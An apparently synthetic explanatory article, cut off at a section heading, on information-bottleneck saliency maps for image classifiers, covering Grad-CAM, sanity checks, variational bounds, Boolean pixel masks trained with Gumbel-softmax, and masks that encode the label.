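# Finding salient image regions with information bottlenecks built in during training or added afterwards

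## Saliency maps and information bottlenecks

An image classifier takes an image and returns a score for each label in a fixed list, such as "tiger cat" or "pneumonia". Most classifiers today are deep neural networks, which return scores without explanations. A saliency map is one attempt to explain the output by giving each region of the image a number meant to measure how much that region matters to it. The numbers usually appear as a heat map over the image.

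Such maps can reveal faults that accuracy figures miss. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using pictures from an image search engine. It did well on validation pictures from the same engine but worse at test time, with 82% accuracy. The saliency maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women, and the network had learned this stereotype. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, accuracy on a more balanced test set was 90%.

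Information bottlenecks are another way to produce a saliency map. They limit how much information from the image the classifier can use. If the limit is tight and the classifier still gets the label right, the parts of the image that got through are good candidates for the parts that matter to its decision.

### Localisation and faithfulness

Saliency maps can be judged on localisation or faithfulness, which are easy to confuse. Localisation measures how well the highlighted region matches a region marked by people, such as a bounding box around the object. Faithfulness measures how well the map reflects what the classifier used, rather than what looks right to a person.

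A saliency map can correctly show what a classifier used and still miss the object in the image. *Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a railway locomotive. A map for such a picture might highlight the tracks instead of the locomotive. The map may be wrong, or the classifier may really recognise locomotives by their tracks. In the second case the map is right, but scoring it against a bounding box around the locomotive will count it as a failure. There is no independent record of what the network used, so we can't check which explanation is correct.

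The simplest saliency maps use the derivative of a classifier's score. Let S(I) be the score for one class on an image I. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) approximate S near a given image I₀ by a linear function, S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w is the gradient ∂S/∂I at I₀. A tiny change to a pixel with a large entry in w changes the score a lot. The map is the absolute value of w at each pixel (for colour images, the largest of the three channels), and computing it takes one backward pass through the network. The map may catch only the most discriminative part of an object. To draw bounding boxes for a 2013 localisation contest, the three researchers therefore spread the bright area outwards with a colour segmentation algorithm that does not depend on the classifier, and reached a top-5 error of 46.4%.

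Grad-CAM works further inside the network, on a feature map, which is the grid of activations that a network layer produces from an image. A late feature map has many channels A₁, A₂ and so on, each responding to some kind of pattern. For a chosen class, Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the class score with respect to each channel and averages it over all positions. This gives one weight αₖ per channel. The saliency map is then

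ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aₖ ),

where ReLU sets negative values to zero, so that only evidence in favour of the class remains. The result is coarse. On VGG-16, a standard network of the time, it has 14 × 14 positions, which software stretches to the size of the picture.

Selvaraju and colleagues tested localisation and faithfulness separately. For localisation, they kept everything above 15% of the map's maximum, drew a box around the largest connected piece, and compared it with boxes drawn by people. Grad-CAM's box for the top prediction was wrong in 56.5% of cases, against 61.1% for gradient saliency. For faithfulness, they compared each map with an occlusion map, made by covering one patch of the image at a time and recording how much the score changed. Grad-CAM's rank correlation with the occlusion maps was 0.254, which is weak but higher than that of the older methods in the comparison. Guided Grad-CAM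 had the highest correlation, 0.261. It multiplies the Grad-CAM map by a sharper one from guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network.

Guided Grad-CAM does much worse on a different test. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the map each time. A map that explains the network should change as the weights are randomized. Gradient saliency and Grad-CAM maps did change, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed nearly the same even after every layer had been randomized. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which can look like a plausible explanation even though it requires no trained network. In a second test, the team trained networks on shuffled labels, which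 the networks could only memorize. The guided backpropagation maps still covered most of a handwritten digit.

These checks have become routine. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the weight randomisation test to a newer kind of network and reports that its maps change as they should. Passing is weak evidence that a map is accurate, because a map can depend on the weights and still misrepresent what they do. Failing may also be weaker evidence than it first seemed, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the data. In its experiments, each image contained two objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed the test, as did the plain gradient.

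### Entropy, mutual information and the bottleneck

Gradient-based scores rank the regions of one picture, but they lack a natural unit, which information theory provides, so a score of 0.3 means little by itself. A low score also does not guarantee that the classifier ignored the region.

The entropy of a random variable Y measures how uncertain its value is:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

With a base-2 logarithm the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a label drawn evenly from ten classes has log₂ 10, about 3.3 bits. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The conditional entropy H(Y|Z) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, once Z is known. Mutual information is the difference:

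I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z).

The mutual information between two variables is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is symmetric, never negative, and zero exactly when the two are independent.

Let X be the image, Y its label, and Z the version of the image that reaches the decision. A large I(Z;Y) means that Z predicts the label well, while a large I(X;Z) means that Z preserves a lot about the image, useful or not. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, proposed trading one off against the other. In their example, a transcript of speech has far lower entropy than the sound wave but preserves the words. The relevant part of the signal depends on the choice of Y, so a different part is worth keeping if Y is the speaker's identity instead of the words.

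In the form that suits saliency maps, the objective is

minimise β I(X;Z) − I(Z;Y).

The weight on the penalty for information kept is β, so a larger β means a narrower bottleneck. Zhmoginov, Fischer and Sandler (2019) use this form in *Information-Bottleneck Approach to Salient Region Discovery* for Boolean pixel masks trained together with the classifier. The original information bottleneck objective, I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y), has β on the other term, so a larger β means a wider bottleneck. The two forms describe the same trade-off, with β in one equal to 1/β in the other.

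### Making the objective trainable

For photographs nobody can compute these quantities directly. Exact solutions exist when all the variables are discrete, or when they are jointly Gaussian, and photographs are neither in any manageable sense. The trouble with I(X;Z) is the overall distribution of Z,

p(z) = ∫ p(z|x) p(x) dx,

an integral over every possible image. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, get round it by putting a simple distribution q(z), such as a standard Gaussian, in place of p(z).

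The step rests on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q), the average of log(p/q) under p. It measures how far q is from p, and it is never negative. Mutual information is itself an average of such divergences, and swapping q(z) in for p(z) leaves a correction term:

I(X;Z) = E[KL(p(z|x) ‖ p(z))]
= E[KL(p(z|x) ‖ q(z))] − KL(p(z) ‖ q(z)),

where E is the average over images. The last term can only subtract. Dropping it gives

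I(X;Z) ≤ E[KL(p(z|x) ‖ q(z))].

This is a variational bound, a computable quantity that is never smaller than the mutual information. It exceeds the mutual information by exactly KL(p(z) ‖ q(z)), so the bound is tight only when q is close to the true distribution of Z.

The label term needs a bound in the other direction. Let d(y|z) be the probability that the classifier gives to label y after receiving z. Then I(Z;Y) is at least H(Y) minus the average of −log d(y|z), and that average is the cross-entropy loss that classifiers minimise anyway. H(Y) is a property of the data and does not change during training. What remains is a loss that an ordinary training procedure can handle:

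cross-entropy + β × E[KL(p(z|x) ‖ q(z))].

All of this requires Z to be random. Murphy (2026) points out in *From independent patches to coordinated attention* that it is hard to give "information" an operational meaning in a standard network, because the network's computations are deterministic and point-valued. If the network turns an image into an exact real number, that number's endless decimal places can in principle hold any amount of detail. Noise wipes out the fine decimals, so two images whose values differ by less than the noise become hard to tell apart later in the network.

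A single number shows the cost. Suppose the network turns an image into a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and Z is a random draw from that Gaussian. With a standard Gaussian for q, the penalty is

½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats.

The penalty is zero at μ = 0 and σ = 1, where Z is pure noise with the same distribution for every image. At μ = 2 and σ = 1 it is 2 nats, or about 2.9 bits. Reducing σ to 0.1 while keeping μ = 2 raises it to about 5.5 bits. The penalty grows without limit as σ approaches zero, so training keeps a value precise only where the precision lowers the cross-entropy enough to offset the penalty.

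On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Alemi and colleagues reduced the error from 1.38% for a plain network to 1.13% with a bottleneck of 256 numbers. The best results came with β between 0.001 and 0.01, where the bound was roughly 10 to 100 bits per image. Above about 0.01 the error rose sharply, and Z held less than the 3.3 bits needed to identify one of ten digits. A bottleneck of only two numbers still predicted well at β = 0.1, so a value of β tuned for one network and loss means little for another.

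The bottleneck must preserve the image's spatial layout to produce a saliency map. Each position in Z must correspond to a place in the image and have its own noise level, or its own switch between visible and hidden. A mask provides this control by setting how much of an image or feature map passes through at each position. The saliency map can then show either the mask itself or the information penalty at each position.

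### An image with two patches

In a toy example, an image consists of two patches. Patch A holds 1 bit, which is the label. Patch B holds 3 bits that are independent of the label, for instance one of eight background textures. A mask can show either patch, both or neither. The table gives the objective, β I(X;Z) − I(Z;Y), for each mask, and the best mask has the lowest value.

| Visible | I(X;Z) | I(Z;Y) | Score at β = 0.1 | Score at β = 2 |
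|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 1 | −0.9 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 6 |
| A and B | 4 | 1 | −0.6 | 7 |

At β = 0.1 the best mask shows A and hides B. At β = 0, showing A and showing everything would tie, because good prediction alone gives no reason to hide the background. At β = 2 the best mask shows nothing, because the penalty for the one useful bit exceeds its reward. Under the exact objective, the best mask shows nothing for any image whenever β is above 1, because Z gets all its information about the label from the image, so I(Z;Y) can never exceed I(X;Z).

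Between these extremes, β sets how much information about the label a region must add for each bit used to show it. Suppose that in some other set of images a patch adds half a bit about the label and takes 4 bits to show. The patch is kept at β = 0.1, where the penalty is 0.4 bits, and dropped at β = 0.2, where the penalty is 0.8 bits, although it is equally informative in both cases. A blank region on the map therefore means that the region added too little information to outweigh its penalty at that β. The classifier may still have had a use for it.

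Zhmoginov and colleagues saw the same two extremes in real training, where their model was very sensitive to β. When β was too small, the mask drifted towards showing the whole image, and when it was large enough, the mask closed completely. They adjusted β during training, or switched off part of the penalty's effect on the mask, to hold the information term near a chosen target.

Suppose the image also has a third patch that is an exact copy of A. The copy adds no information to A, so under true mutual information, showing both still reveals 1 bit about the image and 1 bit about the label. The score at β = 0.1 is −0.9 with either patch or with both, so the objective gives no reason to show or hide the second one.

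Practical methods usually estimate the information at each position separately and add up the estimates, which amounts to choosing a q(z) that treats the positions as independent. Two visible copies then count as 2 bits, and the score becomes 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, which is worse than −0.9 for one copy, so the mask drops one. The extra bit is exactly the bound's overshoot, KL(p(z) ‖ q(z)), which arises because q gives probability to combinations that never occur, in which the copies differ. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that independence will generally not hold, and add that the error can only overestimate the information. This is true and keeps the bound valid, but the overestimate affects repeated evidence in particular and pushes the mask towards discarding some of it.

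Photographs often contain repeated evidence for a class, such as two dogs of the same breed or two wheels on a bicycle. Schulz and colleagues warn that their method may discard some of this evidence when an image contains several instances of an object. They guarantee that if the information bound for a region is zero, the classifier does not need information from that region to get the label right. But they note that the region may still contribute when the bottleneck is absent. In the toy image, for example, the classifier can do without either copy of A, but it fails if both are hidden.

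### During training or afterwards

The objective does not specify whether to add the bottleneck during or after training. Schulz and colleagues add it after training in their method, Information Bottleneck Attribution. They contrast this with two earlier methods, one by Zhmoginov and colleagues and the other InfoMask, which Taghanaki and colleagues (2019) built to localise pneumonia in chest X-rays. Both, they write, "add the information bottleneck already when training the network".

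A training-time bottleneck is present while the classifier learns, so the classifier's weights adapt to the information the bottleneck lets through. A post-hoc bottleneck is added to a trained classifier whose weights stay fixed. Only the bottleneck is then trained, to pass as little information as possible while the classifier still gives the right label.

Murphy argues for building bottlenecks in during training. He says that post-hoc bottlenecks test a network under disturbances it did not encounter in training, which raises doubts about faithfulness. The concern is fair, though he is also recommending a training-time method of his own. A network that has only received clean activations may behave oddly when noise replaces half of them, and the map then reflects that odd behaviour.

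In the image with two copies of A, a classifier trained on whole images may well average the two copies. A post-hoc bottleneck that blocks one copy then leaves a blank on the map where the classifier normally draws evidence. If the bottleneck was present throughout training and always blocked the same copy, the classifier has learned to do without that copy, and the blank is accurate, provided that the shape of the mask itself gives the classifier no information. But the blank is accurate only for that classifier. A hospital that wants to understand the network it already runs would have to retrain it with a bottleneck, and the map would then describe the retrained network.

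## Boolean pixel masks trained together with the classifier

The most direct way to build a bottleneck into a classifier is to cover part of the image before the classifier receives it. Zhmoginov and colleagues (ECML PKDD 2020) train a second network to do this. The mask network takes the whole image and assigns each pixel a probability ρ of being kept. A random draw based on these probabilities determines which pixels to keep and which to black out, and the classifier predicts the label from the masked image.

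The training data contain labels for whole images only, and nobody marks the relevant region. The grid of probabilities serves as the saliency map.

### Yes/no masks and fractional masks

Many attention methods multiply each pixel by a number between 0 and 1, which is easier to train than a Boolean mask, but dimming a pixel does not remove its information. Suppose a pixel takes one of 256 equally likely grey levels and the mask multiplies it by 0.1. The pixel looks almost black to a person, but the 256 inputs still give 256 different outputs, so all 8 bits get through. A classifier trained together with the mask can undo the dimming by making its first-layer weights ten times larger. A Boolean mask that shows the same pixel one time in ten passes 8 bits when it shows the pixel and none otherwise, which averages 0.8 bits.

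Mutual information stays the same under any reversible transformation. Wu, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck*, use this to prove that such a transformation of the input does not change the values of β at which a bottleneck can learn anything. Dimming an image is reversible, so penalising the information in the dimmed image would have no effect until some noise blurred the pixel values.

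Networks use information from dimmed regions in practice. *Spatiotemporal Data Fusion for Precipitation Nowcasting* (2018) compares networks that repair damaged photographs of faces. A network that received the damaged region through a constant half-transparent mask made better repairs than one that received nothing from that region, and the paper attributes most of the improvement to information from the masked region.

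Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025), in *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*, measured how much a strictly yes/no mask matters to a modern classifier. Their model's first stage selects image patches, and its second stage classifies from those patches alone. They tested it on birds pasted onto misleading backgrounds, and on cats and dogs whose usual surroundings had changed. Yes/no masks gave 86.1% accuracy on the birds and 88.6% on the cat-and-dog group with the lowest accuracy. Fractional masks gave 85.7% and 86.3%. Without the second stage, the mask acted only on features deep inside the network, and the figures fell to 76.0% and 75.5%. Each deep feature has a large receptive field, the part of the input image that can influence it, so background information enters the features before the mask is applied. Where the mask acted mattered much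 more in this experiment than whether it was fractional. Zhmoginov and colleagues' mask is yes/no and acts on the pixels, so it prevents background from leaking through either fractional values or receptive fields.

### The loss, term by term

In the objective β I(X;Z) − I(Z;Y), Z is now the masked image X ⊙ M, where M is the yes/no mask and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The information kept about the image splits into two entropies:

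I(X;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|X).

H(Z) measures how varied the masked images are across the whole data set. As in the general bound, a simpler model can stand in for the true distribution: for any probability model g of masked images, H(Z) is never larger than the average of −log g(z). Zhmoginov and colleagues use a variational autoencoder as the model. This is a pair of networks, an encoder that compresses each picture into a short noisy code and a decoder that rebuilds the picture from the code. Its loss adds the reconstruction error to the information cost of the code, and the sum is never smaller than −log g(z). Hence

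H(Z) ≤ E[−log g(z)] ≤ E[autoencoder loss].

The autoencoder receives only masked images. Its loss is low for an image that is black except for one plain patch, which is easy to rebuild, and high for one full of fine detail.

H(Z|X) is the uncertainty that remains about the masked image once the original is known. The only thing left to chance is which pixels the random draw happened to show. Since the draws are independent, the entropy is a sum over pixels that the computer can work out exactly:

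H(M|X) = Σ h(ρ), where h(ρ) = −ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ).

Each h(ρ) is zero when ρ is 0 or 1 and reaches 0.69 nats (1 bit) at ρ = ½. The loss subtracts it to cancel the entropy that sampling the mask adds to H(Z), not to reward random masks. If every image in a data set is the same, a mask that shows one pixel half the time still produces two different masked images. H(Z) is then 1 bit, although the masked image contains no information about which image it came from. Subtracting the 1 bit of sampling entropy brings the total to zero.

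The derivation assumes that Z reveals the mask, so a hidden pixel must look different from a visible black one. If hidden pixels were simply black, they would be identical to the black backgrounds in MNIST. H(Z|X) would then be smaller than the sum, the loss would subtract too much, and the result would no longer be an upper bound. The decoders for MNIST and CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, output one more channel than the images have, which suggests that the autoencoder reconstructs the mask as a separate channel. The classifier may also use information about which pixels are hidden. *Hide&Seek* (2026) describes a predictor that treats a feature's absence as evidence of its value.

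The classifier's cross-entropy again stands in for the label term, so the full loss is

cross-entropy + β × (autoencoder loss − Σ h(ρ)).

The classifier is trained only on the first term and the autoencoder only on the second, while the mask network receives gradients from all three. This causes problems early in training, because an untrained autoencoder reconstructs everything poorly, which leads to an overestimate of the information in any visible region. The distribution the autoencoder has to model also shifts whenever the mask changes.

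In an appendix, the researchers consider penalising only the information about the image that goes beyond the label, I(X;Z|Y). In the plain set-up, this gives the same objective with β replaced by β/(1 − β), so a weight of 0.5 becomes 1. In practice, the change lets the autoencoder use the class label when it models the masked image, which could tighten the bound. The researchers used the original version in their experiments.

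### Drawing a mask and still training the network

Training adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would change the loss. This is difficult with a yes/no draw, because a slightly higher ρ usually produces exactly the same draw. One general solution, the score-function estimator, makes random draws and raises the probability of those with a low loss. According to *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016), the variance of its gradients grows in proportion to the number of draws. A mask takes 784 draws for a 28 × 28 MNIST image and 16,384 for a 128 × 128 photograph.

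Jang and colleagues instead proposed Gumbel-softmax. Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016), in *The Concrete Distribution*, found the same method independently, and Zhmoginov and colleagues cite both papers. The method first moves the randomness outside the network. For a single pixel, draw a number u evenly between 0 and 1 and compute

s = ln(ρ/(1 − ρ)) + ln(u/(1 − u)).

Showing the pixel whenever s is above zero shows it with probability exactly ρ. The randomness now sits in u, which does not depend on any weight, but the jump at zero still has no useful slope. The second step replaces the jump with a smooth curve:

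m = 1 / (1 + exp(−s/τ)).

The number τ is the temperature. Suppose ρ = 0.7 and the draw is u = 0.4. Then s is about 0.44, and the yes/no rule would show the pixel. The smooth mask m is 0.61 at τ = 1, which is far from both 0 and 1, and 0.99 at τ = 0.1. In both cases a small change in ρ changes m a little, so the gradient can reach the mask network.

A low temperature makes the mask nearly binary but makes training noisier. The curve's steepest slope is 1/(4τ), which is 0.25 at τ = 1 and 2.5 at τ = 0.1. At the lower temperature, the slope is almost zero unless s is near the jump, so a few pixels receive large gradients and most receive almost none. Jang and colleagues started with a high temperature and lowered it during training to a small value above zero. On an autoencoder with 200 binary units, their method reached a test loss of 105.0 nats, compared with 112.2 for the score-function estimator.

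The smooth mask brings back the problem that the yes/no mask was meant to solve, because whenever τ is above zero, every pixel passes at some fraction of its brightness. At τ = 0.1, a pixel with s = −0.44 should be hidden, but it passes at about 1% of its value. The fraction changes randomly from draw to draw, which makes the exact grey level hard to recover, but it is still easy to recover which pixels were black, since black stays black at any fraction. On MNIST, that is enough to trace a digit. Zhmoginov and colleagues describe their strictly yes/no test images as "similar to" the ones the classifier saw in training, which implies that the training masks were not quite yes/no.

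There are two defences against this leak. The first is to switch to true yes/no draws for evaluation, as Jang and colleagues and Maddison and colleagues do, so that a classifier that relied on the leak would lose accuracy. *GCE-MIL* (2026), which selects diagnostic regions in microscope slides of tissue, measures the gap between the continuous selection and the discrete one. The gap was 0.017 for the yes/no form of Gumbel-softmax and 0.024 for an ordinary sigmoid with a cut-off, so the leak was small on those slides. The second defence is the straight-through version, which uses the hard mask to compute the loss and the smooth one only to compute gradients. Aniraj and colleagues chose it because they consider Gumbel-softmax maps still soft and argue that only a truly discrete map can rule out leakage. However, the gradients are then those of a slightly different function from the one the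 network computes. In Jang and colleagues' autoencoder test, the straight-through version reached only 111.5 nats.

### Why β opens or closes the whole mask

The objective itself favours extremes. Take a region R that the mask shows or hides as a unit, and suppose the rest of the image is hidden. Showing R with probability ρ reveals ρ H(R) about the image and ρ I(R;Y) about the label, so the objective is

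ρ × (β H(R) − I(R;Y)).

This is linear in ρ, so the best value of ρ is 0 or 1. The best value switches between them at β = I(R;Y)/H(R), the fraction of the region's information that is about the label.

One of the researchers' tests shows why the whole image can flip together. They placed plain grey rectangles at random on MNIST digits and trained the classifier to detect whether an image had one. Each side was 3 to 10 pixels long, and the grey level was between 100 and 255. If all the choices are equally likely, specifying a rectangle's size, position and shade takes about 22 bits. If half the images have a rectangle, a mask that shows only rectangles reveals about 12 bits per image on average, 1 bit of which is the label. This is better than showing nothing for β below about 0.08. Showing the whole image reveals the digit too. Jang and colleagues' autoencoder used 105 nats, about 150 bits,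 for a digit in pure black and white, so showing everything reveals at least 160 bits and is better than showing nothing only for β below about 0.006.

At the start of training, the mask network does not yet distinguish rectangles from digits, so it can only show more or less of the whole image. At β = 0.03, a mask that shows only the rectangles would be best, but opening an indiscriminate mask adds almost 5 bits to the loss and removes 1, so the mask closes before the network has learned the distinction. At β = 0.0005, the mask opens, and hiding every digit would then lower the loss by less than 0.1 bits per image, which training noise can easily obscure. These figures are rough, but they show how a mask can end up showing too little or too much, even though showing only the rectangles gives the lowest loss over a wide range of β.

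Training the classifier together with the mask makes a closed mask hard to reopen. If the mask blacks out every image, the classifier learns only how common each label is. When the mask later lets a few pixels through, the classifier has not learned to use them, so the cross-entropy does not improve and the penalty closes the mask again.

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that adjusting β gives fine control over how much a mask keeps. In *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018) study the case in which the image fully determines the label, which they believe covers most real classification problems. If the bottleneck can take any form, the best one is a copy of the label for every β between 0 and 1, and many different bottlenecks tie at β = 1. Sweeping β therefore cannot produce a series of bottlenecks that each keep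 slightly more than the last. A pixel mask is more constrained because it can only show or hide parts of the image, but the result explains why a small change in β may have no effect or a drastic one.

Sharp jumps also appear in bottlenecks without masks. Wu and colleagues trained networks to tell handwritten zeros from ones after flipping 20% of the labels. Their β multiplies the label term. The networks did no better than guessing when β was below 3.25, and accuracy rose steeply above it. If the weight is on the penalty instead, nothing is learned above about 0.31. With heavier label noise, the threshold for β could be near 500, which corresponds to a penalty weight of 0.002. *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning* (2020) also reports jumps on CIFAR10.

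Zhmoginov and colleagues dealt with this in two ways, both of which set a target for the autoencoder loss instead of a value for β. One stops the penalty's gradient from reaching the mask network once the loss falls below a threshold. The autoencoder keeps learning, but only the classification loss now shapes the mask. When the mask lets more pixels through and the autoencoder loss rises back above the threshold, the penalty acts again.

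The other is to adjust β itself. *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck* (2018), which Zhmoginov and colleagues cite, gives a rule of this type for a different kind of network:

new β = max(0, β + step size × (measured information − target)).

With a target of 12, a measured value of 20 and a step size of 0.001, β rises by 0.008. If the measured value then drops to 10, β falls by 0.002. *Taming VAEs* (2018) similarly tunes the weight of an autoencoder's loss automatically, but its target is reconstruction quality.

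Setting a target for the amount of information solves part of the problem that Kolchinsky and colleagues describe, because training then seeks the best prediction at that amount, which can include the intermediate solutions that β skips. But there is no formula for choosing the target on a new data set. The researchers used 12 for the MNIST rectangles, 25 for rectangles on CIFAR10, 50 for images with several digits and 2,000 for photographs of house numbers. *SMILE* (2026), a recent bottleneck for medical data that also relies on Gumbel-softmax, instead fixes the number of pixels or patches to select. That number is easier to interpret, but fixing it assumes that every image needs the same amount of evidence.

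### Rectangles with a known position

The planted rectangle is the only thing that distinguishes the two classes, so the correct region is known in advance and a mask that opens elsewhere is wrong. In natural photographs the correct region isn't known in advance, because a classifier can rely on an object's surroundings, as when it recognises a locomotive by its tracks. On CIFAR10, the rectangles had random colours and lay on ordinary photographs of animals and vehicles.

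Classifiers that saw only the masked images reached about 98% accuracy on MNIST and 99% on CIFAR10. The masks tended to open around the rectangle and stay closed elsewhere. Classification accuracy doesn't measure where the masks open, so the researchers also compared the average mask value inside the rectangle with the value outside it. The masks appeared less accurate on CIFAR10 than on MNIST, although the classifier did slightly better there. The total visible area also predicted the label better on CIFAR10. This raises the possibility of label encoding, in which the mask itself reveals the label, for example by opening only when there is a rectangle.

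The masks could only roughly follow a rectangle's outline, because the MNIST mask network produces a 6 × 6 grid, computing each cell from a 7 × 7 patch of pixels, and then enlarges the grid to the size of the image. A rectangle 3 pixels wide is narrower than one enlarged cell.

The test also favours this method. A rectangle of a single colour is about the easiest thing for an autoencoder to reconstruct, so showing the relevant region added little to the penalty, while showing the irrelevant digits and photographs added much more. The penalty and the classifier therefore both pushed the mask towards the rectangle. The result shows that the training procedure works when the relevant region is also the simplest, but leaves open what happens when it is more complex than the irrelevant regions.

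### A small digit among larger ones

In a second test, the distractors were digits, like the target. Each image contained two or four MNIST digits, one per quadrant, shifted at random by up to 4 pixels. One digit was smaller than the rest (18 pixels across in two-digit images and 14 in four-digit images), and its identity was the label. The mask network had to find this digit by its size, because the larger ones could also be any numeral from 0 to 9.

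The classifier was right about 95% of the time with two digits and 90% with four, where chance is 10%. For the four-digit images, the researchers measured the mask inside and outside a circle of radius 8 around the small digit. This experiment gives stronger evidence than the one with rectangles because the relevant region has at least as much fine detail per pixel as the distractors, so the mask could not succeed just by selecting smooth areas. Showing the small digit still incurs a smaller penalty than showing a large one, because it covers less area.

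In some runs, accuracy was 10 to 20 percentage points lower on test images than on training images. The mask network may have memorised where to look in the training set, or the classifier may have overfitted to the training digits, and the accuracy figures do not distinguish between the two. The difference matters to anyone using the masks as explanations. If the classifier overfitted, the mask still correctly shows what it saw, but if the mask network memorised locations, the mask points to the wrong part of a new image. Results also varied between runs, so a single trained model is a weak basis for trusting the mask.

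### Counting digits in house numbers

The only photographs in the study without planted rectangles came from SVHN, a collection of house numbers from Google Street View. The label was the number of digits in the picture, from one to four. The researchers resized the crops to 128 × 128 pixels and varied them during training, keeping at least 95% of the number's bounding box inside the frame. They used the boxes only to choose the crops, so the mask network had to learn from the digit count alone to pick out the numerals from the walls, doors and railings.

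With a target of 2,000 for the autoencoder loss, the masks were often transparent around the digits and hid much of the rest. The researchers also showed masks that the trained network produced for 128 × 128 pieces cut directly from high-resolution source photographs, which were unlike the training crops. At much lower targets, the masks mostly hid the digits from the classifier, and label encoding appeared.

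The successful masks are encouraging because the method had no help in locating the numbers, but they are only example pictures, so we can't tell from them how often the mask was right. The task also has no known correct mask built into it. Counting digits takes at most 2 bits of information, much less than reading them, and a classifier could count from the width of the number or the gaps between numerals. A mask that shows whole digits matches what a person would point to, which is evidence of localisation, but the classifier may not have needed everything the mask showed.

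### What the autoencoder counts as information

The penalty in all these experiments is the autoencoder's loss, which differs from the information in the masked image by the autoencoder's modelling error. Zhmoginov and colleagues note that digits with many sharp edges may carry more information than their featureless surroundings, and that autoencoders approximate such edges poorly because they tend to produce smooth reconstructions. Detail is therefore penalised twice, for the information it contains and for the autoencoder's failure to reconstruct it.

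The values in nats also depend on the variance chosen for the decoder. With a Gaussian decoder of standard deviation σ, the reconstruction term is the squared error divided by 2σ², plus a constant. For the house numbers σ² was 1/8, so each unit of squared error added 4 to the loss. Halving σ² would have doubled that amount for the same images. A target of 2,000 is therefore a setting specific to this autoencoder and does not measure how much information the classifier received.

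A better generative model would reduce the mismatch, but the penalty would still depend on the amount of detail. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) tested such models on images of random noise, progressively simplified down to a single flat colour. The models assigned higher probabilities to simpler images, and across data sets complexity accounted for most of the variation in their scores. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) finds the same pattern in a recent family of image generators. The pattern is partly appropriate, since a complex region does take more bits to describe, but many of those bits describe texture that no classifier would use.

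A common alternative is to penalise the visible area directly. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) trains a mask network and a classifier together with a sparsity penalty, a smoothness penalty, and three terms that keep the masked and unmasked predictions accurate and consistent. An area penalty is the same for equal-sized squares of blank wall and brickwork, and it needs no autoencoder, but it no longer has anything to do with information. With an autoencoder, the blank wall adds almost nothing to the penalty, so there is little pressure to hide it once the loss is below its target. An open area in one of Zhmoginov and colleagues' masks may therefore be a region that the classifier needed, or just one that added little to the penalty.

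## Masks that encode the label instead of showing the evidence

A visible region can also help the classifier regardless of what its pixels show. If the mask network reveals a blank corner in every dog image and nothing in any cat image, a classifier trained alongside it can learn to answer "dog" whenever the corner is visible. The saliency map then highlights a corner that contains no evidence about either animal.

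### Why a code is the best solution

Suppose two classes are equally common and the object in each image carries 5 bits, one of which is the label. A mask that shows the object reveals 5 bits about the image and 1 bit about the label, so the objective β I(X;Z) − I(Z;Y) equals 5β − 1. Another mask shows one blank pixel for class 1 and nothing for class 0. The masked image has only two possible forms, so it reveals 1 bit about the image, and that bit is the label. The objective is therefore β − 1, which is lower than 5β − 1 for every β above zero. At β = 0.1, the objective is −0.9 for the blank-pixel mask and −0.5 for the mask that shows the object.

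When β is below 1, no mask achieves a lower objective than the code. Since I(Z;Y) cannot exceed I(X;Z), the objective is at least (β − 1) I(Z;Y), and with two classes I(Z;Y) is at most 1 bit. Label encoding is therefore optimal, and better optimisation makes it more likely. Narrowing the bottleneck does not help, because showing the object gives a lower objective than showing nothing only for β below 0.2, while the code does so for any β below 1. Kolchinsky and colleagues' result that the best unconstrained bottleneck is a copy of the label also applies to pixel masks, because the mask's pattern can hold the copy. Zhmoginov and colleagues acknowledge this flaw in their objective and describe a similar code.

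With more classes, the mask can encode the label in the position of the visible pixel. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) studies methods that penalise the number of visible features instead of the information in them. It proves that if the image determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best mask shows at most one feature. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the position of one visible pixel can distinguish 784 classes. Two visible pixels allow about 307,000 combinations, enough to encode the mask network's certainty as well as its answer.

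Jethani and colleagues found that masks encode the label in L2X, a 2018 method that trains a mask network and a classifier together and fixes the number of visible pixels. With one visible pixel per image, L2X reached 96.0% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 97.8% for a classifier that received the whole image. The brightness of one pixel cannot separate ten digits that well, so the pixel's position must have conveyed the label.

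### Rectangles that stand for digits

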